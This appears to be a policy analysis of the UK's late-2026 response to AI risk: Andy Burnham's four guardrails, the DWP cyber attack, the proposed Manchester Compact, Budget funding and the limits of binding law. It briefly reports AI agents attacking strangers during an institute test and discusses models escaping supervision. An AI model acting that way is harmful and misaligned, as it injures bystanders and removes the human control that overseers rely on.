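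None of these passages mentions hacking. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he put misuse first and loss of control further down his list. In November 2026, loss of control was the risk the directors took to the Prime Minister. The institute had studied it since the beginning, but its staff's tone was now much more urgent. That summer, they had watched agents attack strangers during one of their own tests.

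Burnham discussed the letter and the attack on the DWP in the same session. The problems they raise are connected, because a model that escapes supervision can do more damage if it is good at hacking, but they need different remedies. As far as anyone knows, people attacked the DWP on purpose, and a rule about companies using AI to do AI research would not have stopped them. A hospital with perfect network security would still have reason to worry about a model that nobody could oversee.

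### A sixfold rise in a month

Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which he cited as evidence that "something is changing". The reports came from both public bodies and companies.

He gave no numbers, and the ratio means little without them. His description would fit a rise from 12 reports in six months to 13 in November, or from 600 to 2,000. He was also describing reports of attacks, and victims are probably more likely to suspect AI, and to mention it, in a month when the NCSC is warning about it on the news. But a sixfold rise is too large to dismiss on those grounds alone. Shortly before the DWP was hit, the NCSC had described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, although it said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness.

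### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham wanted other countries to agree to four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office called guardrails:

1. People must be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers must be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
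4. AI must be a force for good, with developers keeping it out of the hands of "bad actors".

The second and third are the most practical and resemble the reporting duties and access powers that Byrne's committee had called for two weeks earlier. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". This would go well beyond what the institute has now, because an expert inside a laboratory could see research that the company never turns into a product. Downing Street left the suggestion out of its published version.

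The fourth is the closest to a rule about hacking, since it would presumably cover selling a powerful model only to vetted security teams. It is also the hardest to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can obtain, including bad actors.

Burnham planned to make the principles the basis of a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain was due to take over the presidency. It would also help other countries test frontier models. The leaders' summit in Manchester was not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

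One clear advantage of the G20 over the group that agreed to testing at Bletchley is that it includes China, whose companies make the best open-weight models. But the G20 cannot pass laws, and the White House had already discouraged its members from writing new global rules.

Burnham said that people at the AI laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that Saturday and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Byrne was not sure the companies would cooperate. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe.

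At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet Committee on AI, which he would chair. This could help with the split between AI security and cyber policy that his July reorganisation had created. With the Prime Minister as chair, the committee can settle disputes between departments, but it has no powers over companies.

He also ordered an urgent investigation into the DWP attack, an expert-led review of its lessons, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government had already admitted in January 2026 that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not meet its 2030 target of protecting every public body against known flaws.

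### The money

Burnham's office said the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous Spending Review. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, identified some of the larger items in the Budget:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
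| AI Security Institute | £120 million over four years | Testing and research |
| NCSC | £70 million | A centre that uses AI to hunt for flaws |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | AI agents that find and fix weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Threats from AI agents that act autonomously |

The institute's share is £30 million a year. If that is on top of the £60 million a year it was already due to get, its budget will rise by half. The funding is a better sign that ministers value testing than the speech is. It could pay for more staff, computing power and cyber ranges, but it cannot buy access to a model whose developer refuses to share it.

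Cyber Shield is the most ambitious of the defensive projects. The NCSC describes it in *Cyber Shield* (2026) as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", which roughly means using AI agents to spot intruders and respond to them. An agent that repairs a hospital's network unsupervised needs wide permissions, so the government would also have to be sure it could control the agent.

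### Does any of this bind a developer?

| Type of measure | What Burnham announced or promised | What an AI developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An offer to evaluate companies' models, with more money for the institute | Nothing, since a company can decline |
| Defence | The investigation, the two reviews, Cyber Shield and the NCSC's new centre | Nothing |
| Diplomacy | The four guardrails, the Manchester Compact and help for other countries | Nothing, unless governments write the principles into law |
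| Binding law | Passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an amendment on government services | Nothing yet, though the Bill's AI clause could lead to duties for some developers |

The offer of evaluation is the clearest example. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. Companies that already cooperate will probably accept, but a company that does not want the institute to see its model loses nothing by ignoring the offer.

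The promised amendment is also modest. The Bill's security duties do not cover the DWP, and the amendment would only commit ministers to review whether those duties should cover government services. Even if the review led to the DWP being covered, the duties would apply to the department and not to the company whose model the attackers used. Fining a government department mostly moves public money from one account to another.

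The Bill's timing is another weakness. Martin reports that nobody expects the authorities to enforce it until 2028, and the NCSC thinks an AI-assisted ransomware attack on infrastructure is highly likely by then.

A less prominent promise in the Budget, to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", could matter more to companies. If software makers had to pay when a flaw in their product let hackers in, they would have a strong reason to fix more flaws before selling it. Ministers might extend the idea to the developer of a model that hackers used, though they have not proposed this. It would be a much bigger legal step, because the hackers would have used the model as a tool rather than exploited a flaw in it.

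### The unpublished action plan

As of 5 December, the government had not published the National Cyber Action Plan, its main strategy for protecting the wider economy. Ministers had meant to publish it by the end of 2025. They postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister, then missed a date in mid-November, and now plan to release it on 9 December. In November a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks by hostile states.

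The Cabinet Office announced part of the plan on 3 December in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The government intends to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks. Both measures would need a new National Security Bill. The plan also includes £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves.

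A payment ban and compulsory reporting would both apply to victims. The ban might work if criminals believe it, since there is little point in locking a council's files when the council cannot legally pay. It would not deter a state that wants to cause disruption, and it would have made no difference at the DWP if the government is right that the attack was not ransomware. Compulsory reporting would give the NCSC better figures, and could show how often attackers use AI if the forms include a question about it.

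On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, suggested that the public open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). This is sensible enough for anyone who might lose access to their money during an attack on a bank, but it would not have helped a Universal Credit claimant who needed to report their earnings that week.
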